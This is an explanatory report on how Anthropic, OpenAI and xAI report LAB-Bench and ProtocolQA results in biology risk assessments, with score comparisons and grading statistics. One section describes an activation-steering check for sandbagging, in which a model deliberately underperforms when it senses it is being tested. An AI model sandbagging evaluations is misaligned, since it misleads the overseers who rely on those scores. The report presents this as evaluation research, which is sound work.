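# How AI developers report LAB-Bench results in biology risk assessments, and what can be compared

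## What LAB-Bench tests and why it appears in biology risk reports

LAB-Bench, short for the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about everyday biology research. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to automate science, released it in July 2024. The questions involve tasks such as reading a figure from a paper, finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or planning how to put a piece of DNA into a bacterium. Companies that build large language models have since used parts of LAB-Bench as evidence on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They picked different parts, changed the format of some questions and compared the results with different groups of people, so two LAB-Bench scores may come from different tests.

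LAB-Bench was originally meant to measure how useful a model would be to researchers. In *LAB-Bench*, FutureHouse's release announcement, Rodriques (2024) wrote that most science tests for AI measured knowledge, whereas these would measure whether a model can perform research tasks. He considered human-level scores across the whole collection necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific assistant. He thought a high score on the hardest questions, a small set on cloning, might be both necessary and sufficient.

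### The eight subsets

FutureHouse divided the questions into eight subsets, each with its own score. The counts below cover only the public questions and come from the *LAB-Bench* page of Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

| Subset | Public questions | What the questions require |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | 199 | Finding a particular research paper and reasoning over its full text. |
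| SuppQA | 82 | Finding information in a paper's supplementary files, where researchers put extra data and detailed methods. |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting a figure from a paper. The model receives the figure as an image, without the paper around it. |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting a table from a paper, also supplied as an image. |
| DbQA | 520 | Looking up specific entries in biological databases, sometimes in more than one database for a single question. |
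| ProtocolQA | 108 | Working out what went wrong in a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step recipe for an experiment, and how to fix it. |
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, which appear in the question as strings of letters. |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning and interpreting molecular cloning, in which a biologist joins pieces of DNA and copies them in living cells. Each question takes several steps. |

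The public set has 1,967 questions, or 80 percent of the full collection. FutureHouse kept the other 20 percent private to check for contamination, which happens when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would indicate that the model was recalling answers without working them out. Published descriptions of CloningScenarios give slightly different question counts because the full subset has 41 questions, of which 33 are public.

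In ProtocolQA, a model gets a protocol that already contains an error, together with the disappointing result, and has to find the fix. It does not design or write a protocol, so short descriptions of the test can mislead. Rodriques summed it up as designing protocols, and Inspect Evals as writing them.

The subsets also differ in how much they depend on software. Many questions in LitQA2, SuppQA, DbQA and SeqQA require a search engine, a database or a program for editing DNA sequences. FutureHouse ran the first models it tested without such tools, while the people who answered the same questions could use anything except AI chatbots. The lack of tools explains part of the wide gap between models and people in 2024, but not the gap on FigQA, TableQA and ProtocolQA, which need no tools. On FigQA, all but one of the models scored close to chance.

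### Question format and scoring

FutureHouse chose multiple choice because, as Rodriques explained, it did not trust models in 2024 to grade free-text answers reliably in most of the categories. An invented question, at the level of a school laboratory, shows the style of ProtocolQA:

> A student wants to extract DNA from strawberries. The student mashes the fruit in a plastic bag, adds a mixture of water, salt and washing-up liquid, strains the pulp through a coffee filter, and gently pours warm water on top of the strained liquid. After ten minutes no white strands of DNA have appeared. Which change would fix the procedure?
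>
> A. Mash the fruit for half as long.
> B. Pour ice-cold alcohol on top instead of the warm water.
> C. Leave out the salt.
> D. Use a finer filter.
> E. Insufficient information.

The answer is B, because DNA stays dissolved in water and clumps together in cold alcohol. A free-text version keeps the same story but leaves out the options and ends with "What one change would fix the procedure?" The grader then needs a reference answer, such as "use ice-cold alcohol instead of warm water", and rules for whether "add alcohol" is enough without the temperature and whether a reply that lists six possible changes earns credit because one of them is right.

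Multiple choice avoids those decisions, but it lets test-takers gain points by elimination. Someone who has never heard of the alcohol step may still know that mashing and salt help to free the DNA, rule out A and C, and guess between the other two. On 108 questions with four substantive options each, blind guessing would give about 27 correct answers. A test-taker who could rule out two wrong options every time would get about 54 right, or 50 percent, without knowing any of the repairs. Rodriques pointed out this weakness at the release and recommended checking multiple-choice results by grading open answers by hand.

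Option E is a way to decline. Because of it, Inspect Evals calculates three figures:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions.
- Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions on which the model did not pick "Insufficient information".
- Coverage is the share of all questions on which the model did not pick that option.

It follows that accuracy equals precision times coverage. Suppose a model declines 28 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its precision is 75 percent, its coverage 74 percent and its accuracy 56 percent. Anyone who compares one model's precision with another's accuracy will therefore go wrong, possibly by a lot. Precision is also easier to inflate. Rodriques noticed that some models did better than chance on the precision measure in CloningScenarios by declining the hard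 questions and guessing on the easier ones, although they could not work out the answer to any of them. Accuracy gives no credit for a declined question. (Declining in this sense has nothing to do with a refusal on safety grounds, where a model will not engage with the question at all.)

### Why developers use it as risk evidence

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report that describes the model and its safety tests. The biology section typically assesses whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help experts create dangerous new threats, or can complete the whole process without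 a person. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a threshold similar to High, based on significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its later card for Claude Opus 5 uses a category named CB-1, which Anthropic links to the synthesis of non-novel weapons.

LAB-Bench includes questions about DNA sequences and failed laboratory protocols, which none of these thresholds mentions. The connection is a hypothesis about what stops a novice. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles is learning to work in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material, and above all "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Tacit knowledge is know-how that rarely gets written down. On this view, a beginner can easily find instructions, but experiments fail for reasons the instructions don't cover, and the beginner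 has no experienced colleague to ask. A model that can diagnose failed experiments might provide the help that colleague would have given. Much of this skill is common to harmless and harmful work, so a developer can test for it with questions about harmless protocols.

LAB-Bench is also practical to use. Anthropic said it included four of the subsets because a public benchmark let it track progress and compare its models, and because this one came with human scores as reference points. Other tests in the same card took more work to grade. For one, outside experts graded answers to 33 questions about biological weapons by hand, and Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable. For another, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and consultants from Deloitte marked the plans. Some thresholds and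 results in this area are also too sensitive to publish. By contrast, a computer can mark all 108 ProtocolQA questions in multiple-choice form at almost no expense, and the questions reveal nothing dangerous. Inspect Evals at one time listed the benchmark under the heading "Safeguards".

FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure risky abilities, as Ho and Berg (2025) observed in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI. They raised two concerns about ProtocolQA in particular, which uses public protocols with artificial errors added. Those errors may not resemble the ones people really make, and a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

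This last objection is strong if the danger is taken literally to be a model's ability to spot a misprint. It is weaker if ProtocolQA is a proxy for general skill in diagnosing errors, because a novice with a perfect protocol will still make mistakes at the bench. But the test should then use bench errors, and the errors in ProtocolQA are mostly in the text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a separate test, TroubleshootingBench, that partly addresses this problem. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, then invented realistic mistakes in carrying them out, such as homogenizing a sample badly. The protocols are not available online, so contamination is also less of a concern.

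Neither test involves hands-on laboratory work, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial that did. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, a method for producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Access to the models was associated with a modest benefit on some measures of performance. Only about four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, models of that generation already did well on biology benchmarks, so the result is a reason to doubt that a high score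 translates directly into better laboratory work by novices.

Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench allows for that doubt. The company classed most of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations, in which a low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score removes that evidence but doesn't show that the danger is real. Ho and Berg interpret biology benchmarks in general in much the same way, and their interpretation seems right for LAB-Bench. As models improve and score higher, however, these tests stop providing reassurance.

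### LABBench2

By the start of 2026, models had matched or passed the human scores on several subsets. In February, Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released a successor to LAB-Bench. It has 1,892 tasks according to the launch announcement, *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026), and 1,912 according to the May version of the accompanying paper.

In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) list the compromises they made in the original LAB-Bench. They used multiple choice to make grading easier. They pasted DNA sequences into the questions because models of the time could not be expected to open a sequence file or fetch a sequence from a database. Some tasks were also unrealistic. For example, models were given a figure cut out of its paper, whereas a scientist would normally have to find the paper first.

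Most tasks in the new version require an open response. FigQA2 and TableQA2 present each item in three ways: as an image, inside the full paper, or with nothing supplied, so the model has to find the paper itself. For the 125 tasks in ProtocolQA2, specialists took longer protocols, some of them unpublished, and introduced an error that would clearly ruin the experiment. The prompt limits the answer to a single error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, which is the grading problem from the strawberry example. CloningQA has only 14 tasks, but each requires a complete cloning plan specifying the DNA, the enzymes and every step. New groups of questions cover patents, clinical trials and the quality of sources.

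Grading is more complex without answer options. According to Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, either a language model judges the answer or a program checks it by fixed rules. If a SeqQA2 task asks for primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out which stretch a laboratory reaction will copy, the program simulates the reaction with the model's primers and checks the product. This allows for many different correct designs, which a list of options could not.

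Every model that Laurent and colleagues tested was less accurate on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, by 26 to 46 percentage points depending on the model and the type of task. Because the drop varies this much, a LAB-Bench score cannot be converted to a LABBench2 score by subtracting a fixed amount. The drop also does not show how much the multiple-choice format had raised scores on LAB-Bench, because the questions are largely new and the answer format, the material supplied and the difficulty all changed together.

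The three versions of the figure and table tasks come closer to isolating a single cause. Scores fell when the model received the whole paper instead of the image, and fell again when it had to find the paper. On SeqQA2, models that accept files scored nearly the same whether the DNA sequence was pasted into the prompt or supplied as a file, but results were very poor when the model had to retrieve the sequence. The way a tester supplies the material can therefore change a score substantially even when the question is the same.

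LABBench2 still doesn't test hands-on lab work, as its developers acknowledge, so it does not settle the doubts about novices. The first version also still appears in risk reports. In September 2026, seven months after LABBench2 came out, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 108 questions from the original ProtocolQA, rewritten for short free-text answers. The whole public subset of the original ProtocolQA has the same number of questions.

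## Which subsets each developer reported

The table below lists the LAB-Bench subsets each developer reported and shows where in the system card the results appear. They can be in the chapter on biological risk, the chapter on general capabilities, or elsewhere. The table also shows whether the developer reported a human baseline, which is the score of a group of people on the same questions.

The table covers six Anthropic cards and one from OpenAI. It leaves out Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and the Chinese developers, so it cannot show which companies reported no LAB-Bench results. Anthropic also released models between the ones listed.

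| Developer and model | Date | Subsets | Format | Part of the card | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | FigQA, ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios | Multiple choice | Biology risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | FigQA, ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios | Multiple choice | Biology risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | FigQA, ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios | Multiple choice | Biology risk | Yes |
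| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | FigQA | Multiple choice | General capability | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | FigQA | Multiple choice | General capability | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios | Multiple choice | Alignment | None mentioned |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | FigQA | Multiple choice | General capability | Not established |
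| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None among the listed tests | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ProtocolQA | Short free-text answers | Biology risk | Not established |

### Anthropic's choice of four subsets

Anthropic was using LAB-Bench as risk evidence by February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that model's card, Anthropic said it chose the four subsets most relevant to "expert-level biological skill". It gave the same reason for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's 2025 review of developers' biological risk tests lists the same four subsets.

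Anthropic did not explain why it left out the other four. Three of them, LitQA2, SuppQA and DbQA, mostly require looking things up, and Anthropic ran its LAB-Bench tests without search or bioinformatics tools. The lack of tools could reasonably explain why it omitted those three, but not TableQA, which needs no tools and is very similar to FigQA.

Anthropic's short descriptions of the test are narrower than the test itself. In its list of biology evaluations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described the LAB-Bench questions as being about skills relevant to wet-lab research. In the equivalent lists for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it changed "skills" to "protocols", although the four subsets were the same and only ProtocolQA is about protocols. The other three cover figures, DNA sequences and cloning, which the lists don't mention.

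### A saturated test that stayed in use

In February 2025, Anthropic considered LAB-Bench saturated for the purpose of choosing safeguards and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". It still reported the same four subsets in the risk chapter in May and again in November.

Anthropic judged the test saturated even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not met the company's own criterion, which was to match or beat people on all four subsets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the new model beat the best scores of the company's earlier models but was still below the human baseline on FigQA, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been below it too. Anthropic must have used a looser standard for saturation, perhaps because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was doing well on the other subsets.

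Anthropic did not explain why it kept a test it had declared invalid for ruling out risk. But it also used LAB-Bench to track progress and compare its own models, and those reasons still applied.

The May 2025 card best shows how much the results mattered, because it covers two models about which Anthropic reached different decisions. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 corresponds to the threshold described earlier, which is significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and Claude Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

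Claude Opus 4 also did better on LAB-Bench, reaching the human baseline on three subsets, while Claude Sonnet 4 only approached it. However, when Anthropic summarized the differences behind its decision, it cited tasks on acquiring a virus, sessions in which experts probed the models, and the models' use of tools. It did not mention LAB-Bench, so the benchmark was probably supporting evidence at most.

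### Why the risk section disappeared

Anthropic dropped the four-subset section after Claude Opus 4.5. The next card, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, has no LAB-Bench results in its biology risk chapter. Anthropic wrote there that it had left out evaluations that became saturated during testing of Claude Opus 4.5 and could no longer help rule a capability in or out, but it did not name them.

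LAB-Bench was very likely one of them. Only two automated biology tests, the LAB-Bench subset and a test of basic bioinformatics, have a results section in the Claude Opus 4.5 card but no section of the same name in the Claude Opus 4.6 card. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on the bioinformatics test and on three of the four LAB-Bench subsets.

Saturation alone does not explain why Anthropic dropped LAB-Bench. In May 2025, Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images, saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average. But it kept that test in the Claude Opus 4.6 card and was still reporting results from it in September 2026. The virology questions are closer to the danger Anthropic worries about than LAB-Bench, which covers ordinary molecular biology, but Anthropic has not said that this was why it kept one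 test and dropped the other.

Anthropic had also largely made the decision that LAB-Bench was meant to inform. It listed the subset among its tests for ASL-3, and its leading models had carried ASL-3 safeguards since Claude Opus 4. By Claude Opus 4.6, the open question was whether a model needed ASL-4 safeguards, which are meant for models that could help state weapons programs. A test of everyday laboratory skills provides little evidence on that question. Anthropic wrote that it ran some ASL-3 tests on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to compare it with earlier models.

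With an image-cropping tool, Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly passed the human baseline on FigQA, the one subset on which Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen short. If its scores on the other three subsets held up, it was the first Claude model to match people on all four, which was the old criterion. But Anthropic stopped publishing that comparison in the Opus 4.6 card, so the public record does not show whether the model met the criterion. Meeting it would not have changed the safeguards, since the model already had ASL-3 protections.

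Anthropic has been clearer about another test, in which models design DNA fragments that could get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named this test and said it would drop the test from future cards because it increasingly doubted that good scores meant the designs would work biologically. The Claude Opus 4.6 card has no comparable statement about LAB-Bench.

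### FigQA as a general capability test

Anthropic reported FigQA for longer than the other subsets because it had started to report it outside the risk chapter too. The Claude Opus 4.5 card was the first in six cards to have a chapter on general capabilities, and Anthropic put FigQA in both chapters. Anthropic wanted to show that giving a model tools and more time to reason affects both its usefulness and its risk.

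Both chapters report the same score with the image-cropping tool, so it should count as one measurement. Only the capabilities chapter also reports a score without the tool or extended reasoning.

The Claude Opus 4.6 card reports the FigQA score only under general capabilities, next to tests of how well the model understands charts and college-level images. Anthropic still regarded the skill as relevant to risk. The biology risk chapter, more than a hundred pages later, cites FigQA as an example of a test of whether a model can speed up research, and notes that such progress can help both useful science and misuse.

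Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed later that month, again lists FigQA under general capabilities and has no LAB-Bench section among its biology risk evaluations. By September, FigQA was also missing from the list of image tests for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### A check for hidden ability

In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic used ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios for a different purpose, to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model might do this if it detects that it is being tested or classifies a biology question as dangerous.

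Researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, for pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was being tested, and the other indicated that it was not. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a pattern associated with awareness of being tested. The researchers then weakened this pattern, and patterns associated with refusing, while the model answered the LAB-Bench questions. If the model had been holding back for either reason, its accuracy should have gone up.

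Anthropic found no significant change on either subset. This is some evidence against sandbagging, provided the researchers found the right patterns. Anthropic called the investigation preliminary and distinguished it from the dangerous-capability evaluations in the risk chapter.

The card therefore contains ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios accuracies for Claude Opus 4.6, in a chart that compares the altered model with a control run. Anthropic did not present these accuracies as a measure of biological risk or compare them with a human baseline. The check does not include SeqQA, the largest of the four subsets.

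### ProtocolQA across developers

ProtocolQA is the closest thing to a shared test. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models, have all used it, but not in a single format. What they report also varies enough, between companies or over time, that two scores labelled "ProtocolQA" may not be comparable.

OpenAI reports only this subset in its card for GPT-6 Astra, with the answer options removed. The choice fits OpenAI's view, described earlier, that troubleshooting is one of the main obstacles for a novice in the laboratory. FigQA and SeqQA are less related to troubleshooting.

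For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, xAI reported a result called ProtocolQA Open-Ended. OpenAI uses the same name, but the two companies' versions are not known to be the same test. xAI also combined several multiple-choice subsets into a single score, which it called "LAB-Bench practical MCQ". This score does not show how a model did on each subset, so it cannot replace any of the separate results in Anthropic's earlier cards.

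Anthropic was also testing protocol troubleshooting in September 2026, but it did not identify the test as LAB-Bench. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test named "Protocols", part of which requires the model to find and fix errors in molecular biology procedures. The model can search the web, run code and edit files while it works. In ProtocolQA, the model chose an answer from a list without tools, so the new scores do not continue the ProtocolQA series that ended with Claude Opus 4.5.

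The two companies also classified troubleshooting differently. OpenAI treated it as evidence of biological risk. Anthropic reported its "Protocols" test under life sciences capabilities, which it described as supporting beneficial research, and used other tests to assess the risk of misuse in a separate chapter. A reader who compared only the risk chapters would find a troubleshooting score for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Mythos 5.1, even though both companies had tested the skill.

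## Protocol troubleshooting: multiple-choice and open-ended scores

Leading models get about 80 percent of ProtocolQA questions right when they choose from a list of answers. When OpenAI removes the list and has its models write the answer, even the best get fewer than half right. xAI, however, reports 87.0 percent for Grok 4.5 and 79.6 percent for Grok 4.6 on an open-ended test with the same name as OpenAI's, roughly twice what OpenAI's models scored in the same few months.

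### Multiple-choice scores

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 81 percent, slightly above the 79 percent that FutureHouse reported for human experts.

Anthropic compared its models with the same experts. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 fell short of them on one subset. That subset must have been FigQA, because Claude Opus 4.5, which did better, was still below the experts on it in November 2025. Claude Opus 4 therefore roughly matched or exceeded the experts' 79 percent on ProtocolQA, and Claude Sonnet 4 probably scored slightly lower. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above 79 percent in November.

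xAI's only multiple-choice result from LAB-Bench is its pooled score for protocol, sequence and cloning questions, which was 71.1 percent in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and 80.7 percent in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Grok's score on the protocol questions alone could be well above or well below these figures.

With scores this high, the multiple-choice version can no longer rule out troubleshooting skill. Removing the answer options makes the test harder with little extra work. OpenAI did this early, and Laurent and colleagues trace its open-response version to the December 2024 system card for o1.

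### How OpenAI turns the questions into free text

OpenAI describes the conversion in much the same words in every card. It works like this:

1. OpenAI takes 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA.
2. It removes the answer options and asks for a short written answer that explains how to fix the procedure.
3. The model writes its answer. It can no longer rule out options or recognize a fix that it would not have thought of.
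4. A grader decides whether the answer is right. In its card for deep research, a system that browses the web to answer questions, OpenAI mentions "a new open-ended answer set", so the grader presumably works from reference answers written for this version.

OpenAI considers the open-ended version harder and more realistic than the original multiple-choice version. It is also closer to laboratory work, where scientists have to figure out why an experiment failed without a list of possible explanations to choose from.

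OpenAI does not say whether ProtocolQA answers are graded by a language model, a person, or a model whose decisions a person checks. It also has not published the reference answers or the marking rules. For its long-form questions on biological threats, by contrast, OpenAI named o1-preview as the grader and said it had checked o1-preview's grades against those of a biosecurity expert.

The grading rules matter because a failed experiment often has more than one plausible cause. In the strawberry example, where the student poured warm water instead of cold alcohol, a model might answer that the student needs more washing-up liquid because the cells may not have opened. That is plausible from the missing DNA alone, but it is not the error the question writer planted. A strict grader would mark it wrong, while a lenient one might accept it. The multiple-choice version avoids this problem because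 "more washing-up liquid" is not one of the options.

### OpenAI's open-ended scores since 2025

The table gives the scores that OpenAI has stated as numbers. The last column converts each percentage into a number of correct answers.

| Model | Date | Score | Correct answers out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, without browsing | February 2025 | 27% | 29 |
| Deep research, with browsing | February 2025 | 28% | 30 |
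| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 43.5% | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 41.36% | 44.7 on average |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | 44.4% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 34.9% | 37.7 on average |

OpenAI ran the test on other models in between and included it in the card for GPT-5.2. In May 2026, it charted the scores of GPT-5.5 Instant and several other models and wrote that all were below 54 percent, the expert score it uses as an indicative threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for professional biologists that was trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did at least as well on this test as GPT-5.5, the model it was built from.

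The table's scores for Astra and GPT-6 Luna are impossible for a single pass through 108 questions. Astra's score of 41.36 percent falls between the scores for 44 correct answers (40.74 percent) and 45 (41.67 percent). It matches 134 correct answers out of 324, so OpenAI probably ran the whole test three times and averaged the results. GPT-6 Luna's score also fits three runs. OpenAI labels the GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scores "pass@1", the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

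Scores rose by about 15 points between February 2025 and July 2026 and have hardly moved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the three models in its family. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6 Sol has clearly improved on its score. Astra's score would be about four points higher if its refusals counted as correct answers, but it would still be below the threshold.

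OpenAI uses four tests to decide whether a model could give a novice meaningful help. Astra scores below the threshold on ProtocolQA but above it on the other three once refusals count as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because models may have saturated them. It treats Astra as having High capability as a precaution, so the low ProtocolQA score did not change this classification.

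Small differences between these scores mean little. The 108 questions are a sample of all the troubleshooting questions that somebody could have written, and another 108 would have given a somewhat different result. For a model that answers a share p of such questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/108)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with p = 0.435, this comes to 4.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice as far, or 9 points either way, from 34 to 53 percent. Running the test three times does little to reduce this kind of error, because it averages out some of the random variation in the model's answers but adds no new questions.

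The margin for a difference between two models is wider, about 13 points assuming the two scores are independent. The true margin is probably somewhat narrower because the models answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The two-point drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is far too small to count as a decline, and even the gap of nearly ten points between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is uncertain. The rise from deep research to GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to be real, provided that OpenAI did not change its grader in between.

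OpenAI's series of ProtocolQA scores is reasonably consistent, though nobody outside the company can check the grading. The number of questions, the description of the task and the 54 percent expert figure have stayed the same since early 2025. OpenAI has revised other tests, such as its set of virology questions, which had 350 items in July 2026 and 322 in September.

### How much guessing explains

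Some of the gap between the two formats is luck. Suppose a test-taker knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options on the rest. The expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

The test-taker gets all of the known questions right, plus one in every n of the others. Solving for k gives

k = (n × accuracy − 1)/(n − 1)

ProtocolQA has four substantive options, so n = 4. An accuracy of 79 percent then implies k = (3.16 − 1)/3, or 72 percent, and o1-preview's 81 percent implies a k of 75 percent. Blind guessing therefore adds only six or seven points to scores at this level.

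A model with k = 75 percent would score about 75 percent on the open-ended version if it could write down every answer it knows. OpenAI's best published score on that version is 44.4 percent, from a model two years newer than o1-preview.

The formula assumes that people and models guess blindly, which is not quite true. If a test-taker can always rule out two of the four options, an accuracy of 79 percent implies that k is only 58 percent. k is higher for someone who picks "Insufficient information" instead of guessing, because they would need to know 79 percent of the answers to score 79 percent. Firm but mistaken beliefs also raise k, because they lead a test-taker to pick wrong options more often than chance would predict, and the test-taker must know more of the other answers to make up for it. The plausible range for k is therefore about 58 to 79 percent, entirely above every open-ended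 score that OpenAI has stated for a model.

The same formula can be used in reverse to predict a multiple-choice score from an open-ended score, assuming the options help only by giving a chance to guess.

| Open-ended score | Predicted multiple-choice score, guessing among four options | Predicted multiple-choice score, guessing between two options |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (deep research) | 46% | 64% |
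| 44.4% (GPT-6 Sol) | 58% | 72% |
| 54% (OpenAI's expert threshold) | 66% | 77% |

None of these predictions reaches the 81 percent that o1-preview scored in 2024. If o1-preview could write correct answers to 28 percent of the questions, as deep research did, that would account for about 30 of its correct answers. It would have needed another 57 from the 78 questions it could not answer without seeing the choices. That is a success rate of 73 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing.

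The options must therefore help the model in more ways than by letting it guess. Recognizing the right fix is easier than coming up with it. A protocol can have dozens of steps, each with a temperature, volume or waiting time that might be wrong. The options narrow these to a handful, so the model only has to judge which proposed change would explain the failed result. Strict grading could also account for some of the difference, since a written answer can be scientifically reasonable and still not match the reference answer. The scores do not show how much each factor contributes.

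The open-ended score is more relevant to a risk assessment, because a novice who asks a model why an experiment failed will describe what happened and will not usually supply four candidate explanations. A multiple-choice test supplies them, so it overestimates how well a model can find an error unaided. But a test that allows one short answer may underestimate how useful the model is to a novice, who can also ask follow-up questions, try the first suggestion and come back with the new result.

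### xAI's scores on a test of the same name

Grok 4.5 scored 87.0 percent on xAI's version of ProtocolQA Open-Ended in July 2026, five days after OpenAI published a score of 43.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6 percent in August. A score of 87.0 percent on OpenAI's version would be 33 points above OpenAI's expert threshold, which no OpenAI model has reached.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
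| Source of the questions | ProtocolQA | LAB-Bench |
| Number of questions | 108 | Not stated |
| What the model has to provide | A way to fix the procedure | The "single most important mistake" |
| Grader | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human scores for comparison | 19 scientists with PhDs | None |
| Treatment of refusals | For Astra, a second score that counts refusals as correct | Tests run without production safeguards |

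xAI attaches less importance to the result than OpenAI does. It places the test in its chapter on biological and chemical risk, but xAI describes ProtocolQA and a bioinformatics test as "non-malicious capability indicators and review triggers". It interprets high scores on them as a sign of broad scientific competence, and relies on its safeguards to block help with weapons.

### Whether the questions are the same

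xAI does not say how many questions its test has, but the percentages contain a clue. A score of 87.0 percent corresponds to 94 correct answers out of 108, and 79.6 percent corresponds to 86 out of 108. Most test sizes cannot produce both figures. With 100 questions, for example, 87.0 percent is possible but 79.6 percent is not. Among all test sizes up to 150 questions, only 54 and 108 can produce both scores in a single run. The public part of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and 54 is exactly half of that.

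The main alternative is the 125-question ProtocolQA2 from LABBench2. A single run of it could not produce either of xAI's scores, 87.0 percent and 79.6 percent. For example, 108 correct answers would give 86.4 percent and 109 would give 87.2 percent. An average over several runs is harder to exclude, because four runs would make 500 answers, and both scores are possible with 500.

xAI's wording is a reason to take that alternative seriously. The original ProtocolQA is about the fix, whereas ProtocolQA2 is about the error itself, and Laurent and colleagues describe its limit on answers as a request for "only a single important error". xAI's description of its own test is very close to this. On the other hand, xAI cites the 2024 LAB-Bench paper as the source of the test, and not the LABBench2 paper, which had been out for several months.

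The best explanation is probably that xAI used the original 108 questions with an instruction similar to the one in LABBench2. The name, the citation and the arithmetic support this but don't prove it. xAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of questions and the prompt.

### The drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6

The newer Grok model scored 7.4 points lower than the older one on the open-ended test but 9.6 points higher on the pooled multiple-choice questions. In its chapter on biology, xAI did not comment on the drop, but reported that the newer model had improved in general biological knowledge.

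The drop is eight fewer correct answers out of 108 questions. The margin of error is about ±6 points for Grok 4.5 and ±8 for Grok 4.6, smaller than for OpenAI's models because scores vary less as they approach 100 percent. The margin for the difference between the two Grok models is about ±10 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Question-by-question results would give a better answer, but xAI has published only the totals. If Grok 4.6 missed eight questions that Grok 4.5 had answered correctly, and answered none correctly that Grok 4.5 had missed, a change that one-sided would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. If it lost 14 and gained 6, the same net drop would be unremarkable.

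The setup may also have changed between July and August. All of Grok 4.5's biology scores are the same as in the earlier card, so xAI probably copied them rather than running the older model again. If so, any change to the prompt or grader in the meantime would have affected only Grok 4.6's scores.

### What could explain the gap between the companies

Chance cannot explain the gap between OpenAI's and xAI's scores. Grok 4.5 scored 43.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference.

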